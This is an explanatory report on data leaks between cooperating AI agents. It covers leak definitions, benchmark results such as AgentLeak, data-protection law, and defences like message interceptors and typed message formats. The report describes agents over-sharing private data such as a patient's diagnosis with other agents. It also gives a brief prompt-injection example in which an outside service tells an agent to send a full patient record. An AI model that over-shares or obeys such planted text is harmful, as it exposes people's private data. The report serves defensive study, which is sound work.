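# Message filtering and field-level memory access control against data leaks between cooperating AI agents

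## How cooperating agents share data, and what a leak is

An AI agent is a language model that acts towards a goal by calling tools, writing to memory and sending messages. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task between them. This lets a developer give each agent a narrow job and a short list of tools, but the agents must then share information, because one needs what another has looked up. They do this through inter-agent messages, which hold text or structured data, and through shared memory, a store that more than one agent can read from or write to.

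Each time cooperating agents exchange personal information, they make another copy of it, and someone who reads only the final answer sees none of these copies. Two defences target these copies. Message sanitization removes, masks or blocks private content in a message before the recipient gets it. Field-level access control sets which agent may read or write each field, which is a single named item in a record, such as a phone number, whereas coarser permissions allow or deny access to the whole record.

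### How the agents are connected

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes a centralized arrangement in which a planning agent coordinates the work and operational agents each carry out part of it. Researchers usually call these a coordinator and its workers. The coordinator breaks the user's request into subtasks and sends each worker an instruction with some background. Each worker reports its results to the coordinator, which assembles the answer.

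A worker knows only what it receives through messages, tools and memory, so the background the coordinator chooses to send largely determines how much private data the worker holds. Coordinators tend to send a lot. In CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, messages between agents carry the full task context, according to *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks inside multi-agent systems.

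Some systems have no coordinator. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that serve a whole team of people, tests a peer-to-peer layout in which the active agent hands the conversation to whichever peer it judges best suited to continue, and each agent sees only the messages it sent or received. In a group chat, by contrast, every message goes to every agent, so one message in a chat of n agents produces n − 1 copies, even if only one recipient needs it. MetaGPT, a framework with separate agents for software requirements, architecture, coding and testing, comes close to this, since every agent in the workflow can see the role messages, according to El Yagoubi and colleagues.

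### One clinic appointment

In an invented example of this copying, a small clinic runs a scheduling agent that coordinates an insurance agent and a messaging agent. A patient, Helen Marsh, asks for a follow-up visit. Her record has five fields.

| Field | Value | Agents that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Helen Marsh | All three |
| Phone | 555-0142 | Messaging |
| Diagnosis | Type 2 diabetes | None |
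| Insurance number | KX-40771 | Insurance |
| Preferred times | Tuesday or Thursday mornings | Scheduling |

Her doctor needs the diagnosis, of course. Booking the visit does not require it, on the assumption that the insurer confirms cover from a name and a number alone. With no privacy controls in place, the booking might run like this:

1. The scheduling agent queries the patient database with her name. The database returns the whole record, so all five fields now sit in the text that the scheduling agent works from.
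2. The scheduling agent sends her preferred times to a calendar tool, which offers Thursday at 9:20.
3. The scheduling agent asks the insurance agent to check cover for "Helen Marsh's diabetes follow-up" and pastes the record underneath. This copies five fields for a check that needs two.
4. The insurance agent sends her name and insurance number to the insurer's lookup service, which replies that the policy is active. The agent then writes a note to shared memory: her name, her insurance number, "diabetes follow-up, cover active".
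5. The scheduling agent sends the messaging agent her name, her phone number and the time. The messaging agent also reads the note in shared memory to see whether the cover is in order, and so picks up the diagnosis and the insurance number, neither of which it needs.
6. The messaging agent passes her phone number and a short text to an SMS service. Helen Marsh reads: "Hello Helen, we have booked you in for Thursday at 9:20."
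7. The system's log keeps the agents' messages and reasoning, and the scheduling agent saves an appointment sheet that gives "diabetes follow-up" as the reason for the visit.

Agents can leak private data in their messages to each other even when the text the user receives contains none. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe an audit of real healthcare workflows in which a scheduling agent sent the patient a confirmation with no private data, while its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record. In their benchmark, private fields leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of runs and through final outputs in 27.2%.

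Their classification has seven channels through which data can escape. They count messages and shared memory as internal and the other five as external, because those five cross the system's boundary. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) adopts the same seven and adds the form the data takes in each, which affects how easily software can detect it.

| Channel | Form of the data | In the clinic | Diagnosis present? |
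|---|---|---|---|
| C1, final output | Free text | Confirmation to the patient | No |
| C2, inter-agent messages | Free text | Request to the insurance agent | Yes |
| C3, tool inputs | Structured | Queries to the database, calendar, insurer and SMS service | No |
| C4, tool outputs | Mixed | Record from the database | Yes |
| C5, shared memory | Structured | Note on cover | Yes |
| C6, logs | Free text | Messages and reasoning | Yes |
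| C7, saved files | Mixed | Appointment sheet | Yes |

Sensitive data is easy to find in a memory field labeled "diagnosis" but harder to find in a message, because agents tend to retell a task in their own words. Software can identify who is about to receive the data only in inter-agent messages and reads from shared memory. The other channels expose a value without specifying a recipient.

### A formal definition of a leak

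El Yagoubi and colleagues define a vault V, the list of private fields in a scenario, and an allowed set A, the fields in V that the task requires. Two domain experts, for example a healthcare compliance officer, rated every field from "definitely not required" to "definitely required", and a field entered the allowed set only if both rated it at least "probably required". Under this strict rule, the median allowed set has 3 fields, while the median vault has 29.

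With C as the set of seven channels, a leakage event occurs when:

∃ vᵢ ∈ (V ∖ A), ∃ Cⱼ ∈ C : sim(vᵢ, content(Cⱼ)) > τ

In words, a leak occurs when at least one private field outside the allowed set appears in at least one channel. The function sim scores how closely the content of a channel matches the field in meaning, so a remark about treatment for diabetes counts even if the diagnostic code is absent. A second language model acts as the judge. The researchers tuned the threshold τ on 200 hand-labelled passages and set it to 0.72. At that setting, the judge misses 7.4% of real disclosures and wrongly flags about 5% of harmless passages.

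For the clinic, V = {name, phone, diagnosis, insurance number, preferred times} and A = {name, phone, insurance number, preferred times}, so V ∖ A = {diagnosis}. The confirmation text contains nothing like the diagnosis, so it should score below τ. The request to the insurance agent contains the word "diabetes" and the pasted record, so it scores above τ. The run counts as a leak because one match in one channel is enough.

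Read literally, the formula counts a leak in the booking even earlier, when the database returns the full record to the scheduling agent. But in their prose, El Yagoubi and colleagues call data inside an agent's own working context "internal exposure" and reserve "leakage" for unauthorized transmission. Their large-scale measurements cover final outputs, messages and shared memory, so the database reply would not count toward the headline figures.

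A more serious problem is that the formula has no term for the recipient. The insurance agent also received Helen Marsh's phone number and preferred times, which it did not need. Another agent did need them, so they belong to the allowed set and the formula does not count sending them as a leak. Elsewhere, *AgentLeak* varies the allowed set by channel, so that a field might be acceptable in a message but not in a saved file. A table of definitions in the paper treats all vault data as unauthorized for internal propagation. Under that definition, even sharing the name and insurance number is a leak, and the insurance agent could not do its job without a violation.

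Ogundoyin and Ikram's definition of a leak depends on the recipient. A rule returns "allow" or "sanitize" for each combination of value, channel and recipient, and a leak happens when an unauthorized recipient can recover the value. Under this definition, the phone number leaks if it reaches the insurance agent but not if it reaches the messaging agent, which fits common sense about the clinic better than any of the *AgentLeak* readings.

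Defining a leak by who receives the data also changes what a test can detect. Across 485 scenarios in several layouts, the leak rate regardless of recipient stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But the share of scenarios in which private data reached agents found only in the larger layouts rose from 0% to 52.2%. The baseline figure is 0% by construction, because its two agents have no additional agents to leak to. Defining leaks this way requires someone to specify who may receive what.

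### Why sharing inside one system can be wrong

Under the principle of data minimization, each agent should receive only the personal data its purpose requires, even though all three belong to the clinic. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. American health law has a similar rule that also applies inside an organization. Under *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the federal health department (HHS), a clinic must identify which people need which types of health information to do their jobs. The rule exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, so a doctor may see the whole record, but it does not list insurance checks as exempt. The AEPD applies minimization to each operation as well as to the task as a whole.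 In its example of an automatic e-mail reply, the step that checks the grammar does not need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message needs the name but has no reason to analyse the content. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, the UK regulator's report on AI agents, rules out giving an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later.

The other answer is contextual integrity, a theory from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004). It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its setting. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things that such a norm specifies: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition attached to the flow, such as consent or confidentiality. Helen Marsh's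 doctor can send her diagnosis to a specialist in confidence without any loss of privacy. If the same diagnosis goes to an agent that sends text messages, the recipient has changed and the norm no longer covers the flow.

Researchers often cite contextual integrity and data minimization together, although the two ideas conflict. Nissenbaum refuses to equate privacy with data minimization and does not treat every data leak as a privacy harm. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that they ground their definition in contextual integrity, but their formula tests minimization, by checking whether the task required the field. They acknowledge that a positive result shows only that an agent broke a sharing policy, which may harm nobody. It also means that more copies exist for a compromised agent to steal or a log to retain. They do not claim that the benchmark measures actual breaches, in which the data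 goes on to reach an unauthorized party.

### Three causes of leaks

The clinic's leak happened without an attacker. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute such leaks to misconfiguration, framework defaults and overly helpful models, and half of their 1,000 scenarios involve no attacker. Ogundoyin and Ikram describe the mechanism as a single step. A user gives a value to agent A, which has permission to hold it, and A forwards it during ordinary work to agent B, which lacks that permission.

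A hostile agent or tool is a different problem because somebody is trying to get the data out. A weak adversary in *AgentLeak* controls only what the agents read, such as a web page, a document or an outside service's reply. In the clinic, the insurer's lookup service might return text instructing the insurance agent to send the full patient record for "verification". A strong adversary controls part of the system itself, through a compromised tool, a malicious software component or one of the agent roles.

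Data can also cross from one user to another when several people share the same agents or memory. Suppose the note about Helen Marsh stays in shared memory and the messaging agent reads it the next day while writing to another patient. Such leaks are usually accidental, like ordinary over-sharing, but a definition based only on what the task needs can miss them. Gupta and colleagues therefore label each fact by whether the task requires it and by which users may know it. A colleague arranging a meeting may need to know that someone is unavailable from 10 to 11, but should not learn that the reason is a medical appointment. In their benchmark, revealing a fact to a user who has no right to see it is a violation even if the task requires that fact. The AEPD recommends considering separate memory compartments for different users and cases, which would keep Helen Marsh's note away from the next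 patient's booking.

### Measuring leaks and completed work

The leak rate is the share of runs in which at least one private field outside the allowed set appears in a given channel. The task success rate is the share of runs in which the agents complete the task correctly. Suppose the clinic handles 200 requests. The diagnosis appears in inter-agent messages for 120 requests and in the final output for 10, and the agents book 180 appointments correctly. The leak rate is then 60% for messages and 5% for final outputs, and the task success rate is 90%. Neither rate is very informative without the other, because agents that sent nothing would have a leak rate of 0% but would also book no appointments.

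El Yagoubi and colleagues judge task success with fixed rules where an answer is checkable, such as the date of an appointment, and with a language model where it is not. For leaks, they record only whether each channel leaked in each run, so a message that reveals one phone number counts the same as one that reveals a full medical history. Gupta and colleagues instead report the fraction of inappropriate facts that leaked, counting a fact if it leaked in any of three repeated runs. A 20% leak rate therefore describes different amounts of leakage in the two benchmarks.

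## The view that only the final output needs guarding

### The case for guarding the exit

A manager at Helen Marsh's clinic might object to the word "leak", because Marsh's diagnosis moved from one piece of the clinic's software to another and nobody outside the clinic learned anything. Ordinary booking programs pass whole records between their modules, and no one considers that a violation. On this view, an organization's agents form a single trusted party and coordinate by sharing context. Harm begins when data reaches someone who should not have it, so the check belongs where data leaves the system.

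A check on the final output is also practical because the developer builds it once, however many agents there are, and it still works when something has gone wrong earlier. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system in which a language model compares every response with lists of expected and prohibited content before the user sees it. This guardrail may block a response that discloses confidential information even when an attack has already influenced the agent.

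AgentPrivAudit, a tool from *AgentPrivArena* (2026), extends the idea from the final text to every outbound write (any action that sends information out). One component keeps a list of what the agent has read and may add a short advisory note, but it never withholds or alters a record. Before each outbound write, a second component lets the content pass, makes it more abstract or blocks it.

Many benchmarks also rest on the assumption that only the final output needs guarding. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, sorts runs by whether the agent completed the task and whether its output contained a leak. According to El Yagoubi and colleagues, AgentDojo, a test of attacks hidden in what an agent reads, also audits only final outputs.

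Output filters have drawbacks. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a critic model edited finished answers from agents with long-term memory. It could keep the text, delete exact passages or, if nothing useful would remain, refuse. The critic suppressed the disclosures that the researchers measured but increased refusals. It also needed an explicit statement of what each answer could contain, so a developer who filters only the final output must still decide who may know what.

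### What AgentLeak measured

El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Between October 2025 and January 2026 they ran every scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. They dropped 21 runs for timeouts or incomplete recordings, which left 4,979 pairs of single-agent and two-agent runs, each pair on the same scenario and model.

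| Channel | Leak rate, one agent | Leak rate, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Inter-agent messages | None exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None exists | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The outputs leaked less data when two agents split the task, which is an improvement by the standard of anyone concerned only with outputs. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that coordination reduces the pressure on any single output. They concede that the coordinator also received a more structured description of the task, which may have shortened its answers.

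In 2,076 runs, or 41.7%, the output was clean but a message or memory entry leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as output-only audits missing 41.7% of violations, which understates their result because the 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. Of the runs that leaked somewhere (68.9% of the total), an output check would have passed about 60%. Healthcare had the highest share of runs with a clean output and an internal leak, at 62.4%, and corporate work had the lowest, at 24.6%.

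The models differed widely. The last column below divides the runs with only an internal leak by all the runs that leaked.

| Model | Output leaks | Message leaks | Clean output, internal leak | Leaking runs that an output check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% | 61% |
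| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% | 45% |

Output checks missed the largest share of leaking runs in the two models whose final outputs leaked least. Someone who compared only the final answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 would choose GPT-4o, even though its messages between agents leaked more often.

One explanation for the gap is that agents hand over the full context of a task when they delegate it. Another is that models leak more when the recipient appears to be a machine. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested the second explanation by changing only the prompt's one-sentence description of the recipient. Across four models and 222 scenarios, the share of plain-text responses that leaked rose from 83.3% for a human recipient to 94.8% for an AI agent. In JSON, a structured format for exchanging data,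 it rose only from 82.6% to 83.1%. The paper confirmed the effect on GPT-4o but not on Llama 3.3. In a follow-up test, GPT-4o also disclosed more to a human engineer in a data workflow than to an ordinary user, so a technical setting may matter as much as a non-human reader.

Data can also leave a system by routes other than the final text. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Leaks into logs were even more common. In over 65% of scenarios, data leaked through a tool call or a log but not through the answer to the user. Their classification counts both channels as external, so these results weaken the case for guarding only the final output, even if only external leaks matter. Anyone who wants to guard only the exits has to guard all of them, including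 logs. AgentPrivAudit attempts to do this for outbound writes.

### What existing defences stopped

El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested existing defences on a smaller set of scenarios with no attacker. These defences included Llama Guard and PromptGuard, which are filter models from Meta, and a privacy prompt, which is an instruction to the agents.

| Defence | Output leaks | Internal leaks |
|---|---|---|
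| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Role separation | 22% | 28% |
| Output sanitizer | 1% | 31% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

The output sanitizer did almost exactly what its supporters promise. It failed on internal channels because it doesn't process messages or memory entries, so this failure doesn't show how well filtering would work there. When the team applied similar redaction to messages and memory in a separate prototype, internal leaks fell to 2.4%.

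In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, a replay study on the benchmark, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also report that filtering only the output can make final answers look safe while internal channels remain exposed. Because a replay starts from existing runs, it does not test the leak rates themselves.

In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 496 attacked cases from the benchmark. Without a defence, messages leaked in 92.7% of cases and memory in 51.6%. Faramesh, an existing defence that had cut successful attacks on a different benchmark to zero, left both rates unchanged. Ma and Schmid argue that authorizing external actions and keeping raw data away from the agents are separate jobs. An agent that has already read a secret can pass it on internally even if a guard later blocks an e-mail containing it.

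### Problems with the figures

The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Terra on the same benchmark and found leaks in 23.1% of attacked cases, counting leaks through any of four channels.

A larger difficulty concerns the role of attacks. In a separate test of four frameworks without attackers, El Yagoubi and colleagues found message leaks in 28% to 35% of runs. They say that adding attacks raises the figure to 68.8%. Their own breakdown of the main data contradicts this:

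| Runs | Output leaks | Message leaks | Memory leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 26.6% | 69.3% | 46.4% |
| Weak attacker | 28.4% | 70.6% | 48.2% |
| Strong attacker | 26.8% | 66.3% | 45.9% |

Attacks made almost no difference to the leak rate, so something else must explain the twofold gap between two sets of benign runs, perhaps the choice of scenarios or the way the team connected the agents. A developer therefore cannot tell whether to expect leaks in a third of ordinary runs or in two thirds. In the team's later work on recipients, a non-adversarial check of single responses found leaks in only 12%.

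The defence test has a similar problem. With no defence, outputs leaked more often than internal channels (48% against 31%), the reverse of the main data. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the high output figure to their choice of tasks that call for more disclosure. That does not explain why internal leaks fell to less than half the rate of other benign runs.

Ogundoyin and Ikram found that the choice of framework alone produced a 150-fold spread in leakage when the layout of agents was held fixed. This contradicts the view that the narrow range across frameworks is a sign that the problem is the same everywhere. A company cannot use any of these percentages as an estimate for its own system.

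Some of the published numbers do not match. El Yagoubi and colleagues' project page lists results for Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are not in the paper, and gives GPT-4o an output leak rate of 29.4% instead of the paper's 17.2%. Yet its averages for messages, outputs and missed violations match the paper's to one decimal place. Two different sets of models are unlikely to produce the same three averages, so at least one of the tables is probably wrong. Within the paper, the run counts by type of attacker add up to 4,949, thirty short of the total. A breakdown of leaks by detection method covers 226 instances, although a rate of 68.9% implies about 3,430 leaking runs.

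In both versions of the table, messages leak more often than outputs for every model. This ordering is more reliable than the size of the gap.

### Three levels of harm

Even perfect figures would not resolve the clinic manager's complaint, because the benchmark counts over-sharing between trusted agents as leakage. El Yagoubi and colleagues anticipate this complaint and distinguish three levels of harm.

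| Level | Meaning | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Policy breach | An agent shares more than the task requires | The insurance agent receives the diagnosis |
| Added risk | Extra copies make a later breach more likely | The diagnosis stays in shared memory and the logs |
| Actual breach | An unauthorized party obtains the data | An intruder reads the logs |

Their benchmark mainly measures policy breaches, which they concede may be acceptable if an organization fully trusts its agents and secures its logs. That is close to the clinic manager's position, so the disagreement is about how often real organizations meet those conditions.

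*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that even within one organization, staff records, financial systems and legal documents usually sit behind separate permissions. An agent with access to one of them can pass details to an agent in another department while doing its job correctly. The users of a shared system also have different rights, as Gupta and colleagues stress. An output filter can catch some of these leaks if it knows who is asking and what that person may see, but it cannot catch a manager browsing a shared memory store directly.

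Some agents belong to other companies. If the insurance agent belonged to the insurer, for example, the clinic's message to it would leave the clinic before there was any final output. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizations, includes filters that act before the final output and recommends testing for leaks in handoffs, intermediate data and memory writes.

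The boundary can be hard to see even when one team runs all the agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues reached their models through OpenRouter, so messages they class as internal passed through another company's servers. Filtering messages would not by itself prevent this exposure, because the coordinator's model had already received the record.

Evidence is mixed on whether internal copies lead to breaches. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a prompt was the only protection for certain values, which reached the model in all 439 trials. They appeared in the final answer in 5 of 220 ordinary requests and 56 of 219 attacked ones. A test of outputs alone would have passed three of the nine configurations, although the model held the protected values in all nine. Defenders of output checks can point to the low rate in ordinary use, but the rate under attack was about one in four.

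Counting internal copies is a poor way to estimate harm, because more exposure does not reliably make a breach worse. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) tested agents that retrieved varying amounts of stored text. Retrieving more could make a complete secret harder to extract while still leaving some leakage, and the effect depended on the model provider and the target.

### What the law requires inside one organization

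Neither European nor American law exempts internal sharing from data minimization. Article 5 of the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, applies minimization to all processing of personal data, which Article 4 defines to include use and transmission. Article 25 requires organizations to limit by default how much data they collect, how extensively they process it, how long they keep it and how accessible it is. These duties apply even if the data never leaves the organization. El Yagoubi and colleagues read the regulation correctly on this point.

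However, necessity under the articles depends on the purpose, and the articles do not mention software components. Booking Helen Marsh's visit does not require her diagnosis, so the clinic would struggle to justify pasting it into a request about insurance cover. Her phone number is a harder case because the booking does require it, and Article 5 does not settle whether the insurance agent's copy is excessive. The Spanish authority's guidance, which applies minimization to each operation, suggests that it is.

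HIPAA, the American health privacy law, is more explicit, because its minimum necessary standard covers both uses and disclosures of health information. Its Privacy Rule defines "use" to include sharing within the organization and "disclosure" as release outside it. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that messages between agents could count as disclosures. By the rule's definitions, a message between two of the clinic's agents is a use, but the standard covers it either way.

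The rule does not clearly cover the agent itself. The clinic must work out what the people in its workforce need, and a software agent is not a member of the workforce. A regulator could treat the agent as a tool of whichever employee relies on it, or look at the people who can read its messages and logs. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the legal status of data flows between agents is unsettled. Their leak rates therefore do not measure how often the law is broken, although a clinic that ignored internal sharing altogether would be hard to defend under either law.

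### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct evidence would be investigations of real breaches that trace the stolen data to a message, a memory entry or a log of agent traffic. El Yagoubi and colleagues do not report that any outsider obtained the medical record from their healthcare audit. If investigators kept finding that data escaped through internal copies, the claim that harm begins when data leaves the system would no longer justify leaving those copies unguarded. The case for guarding only the final output would look much stronger if nearly all incidents involved final answers or outbound tool calls.

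An experiment could provide evidence sooner. Researchers could plant unique false records in two copies of a working system, guard every exit in both, and add internal controls to only one. Over several months, they would count how many of the records reached people not permitted to see them, including employees and other users. Equal counts would suggest that the internal controls add little protection. The test would need current models and realistic access to logs and memory, because if nobody could read the internal copies, the experiment would be biased from the start towards the view that only exits need guarding.

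Answering the legal question would require a regulator's ruling on a case where agents over-shared personal data but the data never left the organization.

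## The view that messages between agents should be filtered

A clinic that wants to prevent over-sharing can put an interceptor between its agents. This software inspects each message or memory operation and can change or block it. Supporters argue that ordinary permissions are not enough. The scheduling agent needs Helen Marsh's record to do its job, but permission to read the record does not limit what the agent then writes to the insurance agent. *MNC* (2026), a proposal for private communication between agents, is motivated by this problem.

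Filtering a message also prevents later copies. After reading the diagnosis, the insurance agent can copy it into shared memory, a log or a query to an outside service, and each of those would need its own guard. Some evidence suggests that direct copying of this kind is the main problem. Ogundoyin and Ikram searched for cases in which agents pieced together a private value that no message had stated, and confirmed none in 179,098 checks on single channels, pairs of channels and pairs of agents. Their result covers one set of scenarios, however, and *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that a chain of agents can leak substantially even when each agent respects its own privacy limit.

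### What happens to a message

In the clinic, the scheduling agent's request to the insurance agent came with Helen Marsh's whole record pasted underneath. An interceptor would handle the request as follows:

1. It catches the message after the scheduling agent has written it and before the insurance agent receives it. A later check would come too late, because the insurance agent could already have acted on the text.
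2. It identifies the private content, which includes the five pasted fields and also the word "diabetes" in the request itself.
3. It looks up what the insurance agent may receive, which is the name and the insurance number.
4. It passes, masks or blocks the message, or delivers it with a warning.

Masking suits this request because it blanks out everything except the name and number, which are all the insurance agent needs to check the cover. Blocking would stop the whole message, and the scheduling agent would have to write another. A warning would deliver the whole message and add a line to the log, which helps a developer test new rules but does not protect Helen Marsh.

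*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an interceptor that tracks which records data came from. Because a blocked agent may send the same message again, the interceptor attaches guidance to each refusal and directs the agent to request access properly.

An interceptor is a reference monitor if every covered operation must pass through it and it decides by fixed rules. An interceptor that misses one route between two agents is not a reference monitor, however well it cleans the messages that pass through it.

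### Detecting private content

Software can look for private content in three ways. Pattern matching searches for text in a known format, such as the groups of three, two and four digits in an American social security number. Entity recognition uses a trained model to label names, addresses and similar items. A language model acting as a judge, as in the AgentLeak benchmark, can also catch private content that has been reworded.

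El Yagoubi and colleagues tested the detector behind their benchmark on 1,000 passages, adding its parts in stages.

| Detector | Leaks found | Flags that were correct | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted markers | 8.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Markers, formats and entities | 18.0% | 98.9% | 0.2% |
| Model as judge, alone | 92.6% | 94.1% | 6.2% |
| All of these | 93.4% | 95.2% | 4.8% |

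The 8% figure is weak evidence about pattern matching in general. The paper labels that row as regular expressions, but the software searches only for unique strings that the researchers had planted in the data, and real patient records contain none. The 18% figure is more informative, but it measures standard-format matching and entity recognition together, so their effects can't be separated.

The bottom two rows are hard to reconcile. If a passage counts as a leak whenever any part of the detector flags it, adding parts cannot lower the false-alarm rate, yet the rate falls from 6.2% to 4.8%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 4.8% as the false-alarm rate of the judge alone.

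El Yagoubi and colleagues also report that 82% of leaks are paraphrases, which pattern matching would miss. This figure appears to rest on the 226 leaks they break down by detection method, of which 18 were planted markers, 24 were standard identifiers and 184 were paraphrases. The sample is small, and the share would differ in a business whose agents mostly exchange account numbers.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also found that, in one layout, Gemini-3.7-Flash most often forwarded content with no fixed format for a filter to match. It forwarded internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal history in 63.6%, but forwarded structured items such as phone numbers and account numbers at rates between 0% and 3.7%.

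The best threshold for a benchmark may not be the best for a live filter. At a threshold of 0.60, El Yagoubi and colleagues' judge missed 2.8% of leaks and flagged 12.4% of harmless passages. At 0.85, it missed 21.3% and flagged 1.2%. Even their compromise setting, with a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, would interfere with a lot of ordinary work. If errors are independent, the filter would wrongly alter at least one message in 63% of workflows containing 20 harmless messages.

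The threshold does not carry over between judges either. Ogundoyin and Ikram used a different model as the judge, and it missed six of 32 leaks at the benchmark's threshold of 0.72. At 0.50 it missed two, with no additional false alarms.

More recent detectors vary widely. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared general language models with small specialized ones at finding private passages in conversations. The score below is F1, which combines the share of private items found with the share of flags that were correct. The score also credits correct labels for each item's type and sensitivity.

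| Detector | Conversations dense with private data | More typical conversations | Seconds per dense message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 35.5 | 85.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.0 | 88.1 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.4 | 86.6 | 32.9 |
| MemPrivacy, 4 billion parameters | 86.0 | 94.5 | 2.1 |

OpenAI's filter, released in April 2026, classifies each word or word fragment and is the closest of these to entity recognition. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filter because it has only eight categories of private data, half of the dense conversations are in Chinese, and the MemPrivacy model was trained on other conversations from the same dataset. Still, MemPrivacy also led on the typical conversations, which came from a different source.

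Speed matters because agents wait for each other. At 33 seconds per message, checking ten dense messages one after another with Gemini 3.1 Pro would take more than five minutes. A developer could save time by sending only risky messages to the judge. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's scripted conversations, turns that asked an agent to confirm a value led to its disclosure 25.9% of the time, and no other type of turn did so more than 2.7% of the time. Confirmation requests accounted for 574 of the 996 disclosures.

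The judge model also receives private data. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* gives it the full text of every protected record that might have influenced a message. If an outside company runs the model, the filter sends those records to that company. A small model on the clinic's own computers would avoid this.

### The AgentLeak interceptor

El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype for messages and memory that masked private fields not allowed in a given channel. It also blocked agents from sending raw records to each other or writing them to memory. They ran it on 120 scenarios in CrewAI and LangChain, with 30 from each of the four domains and 40 from each of the three attack categories.

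| Measure | Without interceptor | With interceptor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal leaks | 31.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% to 6.8%, for the rate with the interceptor |
| External leaks | 8.2% | 8.1% | Not given |
| Task success | 78.6% | 73.9% | 1.2 to 8.2 points, for the drop |

This is the most direct evidence that filtering messages can work. Even at the top of the interval, the interceptor removed more than three quarters of internal leaks. The 4.7-point drop in task success came mostly from scenarios in which agents legitimately needed to share data. Task success fell much further, to between 35% and 65%, in a separate set of 50 scenarios where the team stopped agents from sharing any sensitive data.

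However, the prototype had a large advantage because it received, for every scenario, the same lists of private and allowed fields that the benchmark used to count leaks. A deployed filter would need another source for this information, since a clinic has no file that lists everything private about Helen Marsh and the fields each task requires.

The result is also puzzling because a filter that masks known field values should miss most leaks if most are paraphrases, yet this one missed very few. The prototype may also have recognized rewordings, or agents may paraphrase less once they can no longer exchange raw records. El Yagoubi and colleagues do not describe the filter in enough detail to tell which, and anyone building a similar one would need to know.

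The sample is small, and its exact size is unclear because none of the percentages corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 120, or out of 240 if every scenario ran on both frameworks.

### Filtering by recipient

Ogundoyin and Ikram's interceptor, RECONS, alters a detected value only if their rules bar the recipient from having it. A filter that treats every private value alike will remove Helen Marsh's phone number even from the message to the agent that has to text her.

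Without a filter, 96.7% of the unauthorized disclosures in the test went through. RECONS reduced this to 29.25%, and redacting everything the detector found reduced it to 28.3%. However, RECONS kept 94.1% of the disclosures that the rules permitted, while blanket redaction kept 20.5%. Presidio, a widely used tool for finding and masking personal data, let through 35.5% of unauthorized disclosures and also did not take recipients into account.

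Looking up the recipient therefore reduces protection by about one percentage point but preserves most of the legitimate communication. It does not help when the detector misses a value, which caused 95.5% of the remaining disclosures. In most of the other cases, the software could not identify the recipient.

The gap between RECONS's 29.25% and the AgentLeak prototype's 2.4% fits this explanation, since the prototype had been given what to look for. But the two teams counted different things in different scenarios, so the figures do not show which filter is better. RECONS was also given its permissions through the roles and access rules in each scenario, so its test shows how well software can apply good rules but not whether a clinic could write them.

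### Maris: forms in place of free text

Maris, a privacy layer for multi-agent frameworks, avoids much of the detection problem by making agents write messages in predefined formats. Before the system runs, a language model reads the description of the task and the agents' roles and drafts a list of message types, each with named and typed fields. A "patient record" message might have fields for a name, a phone number and a diagnosis. The developer then writes rules about who may receive each message type and which of its fields.

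While the system runs, an agent can send only messages of these types. A checker confirms that the message type exists, that no required field is missing and that each field holds the right kind of data. If the message fails, the agent receives an error that identifies the problem, then rewrites the message, up to a limit the developer sets. Once a message passes, the reference monitor records a separate event for each recipient and checks each event against the rules. Because the phone number is in a field called "phone", the monitor can find it without a judge.

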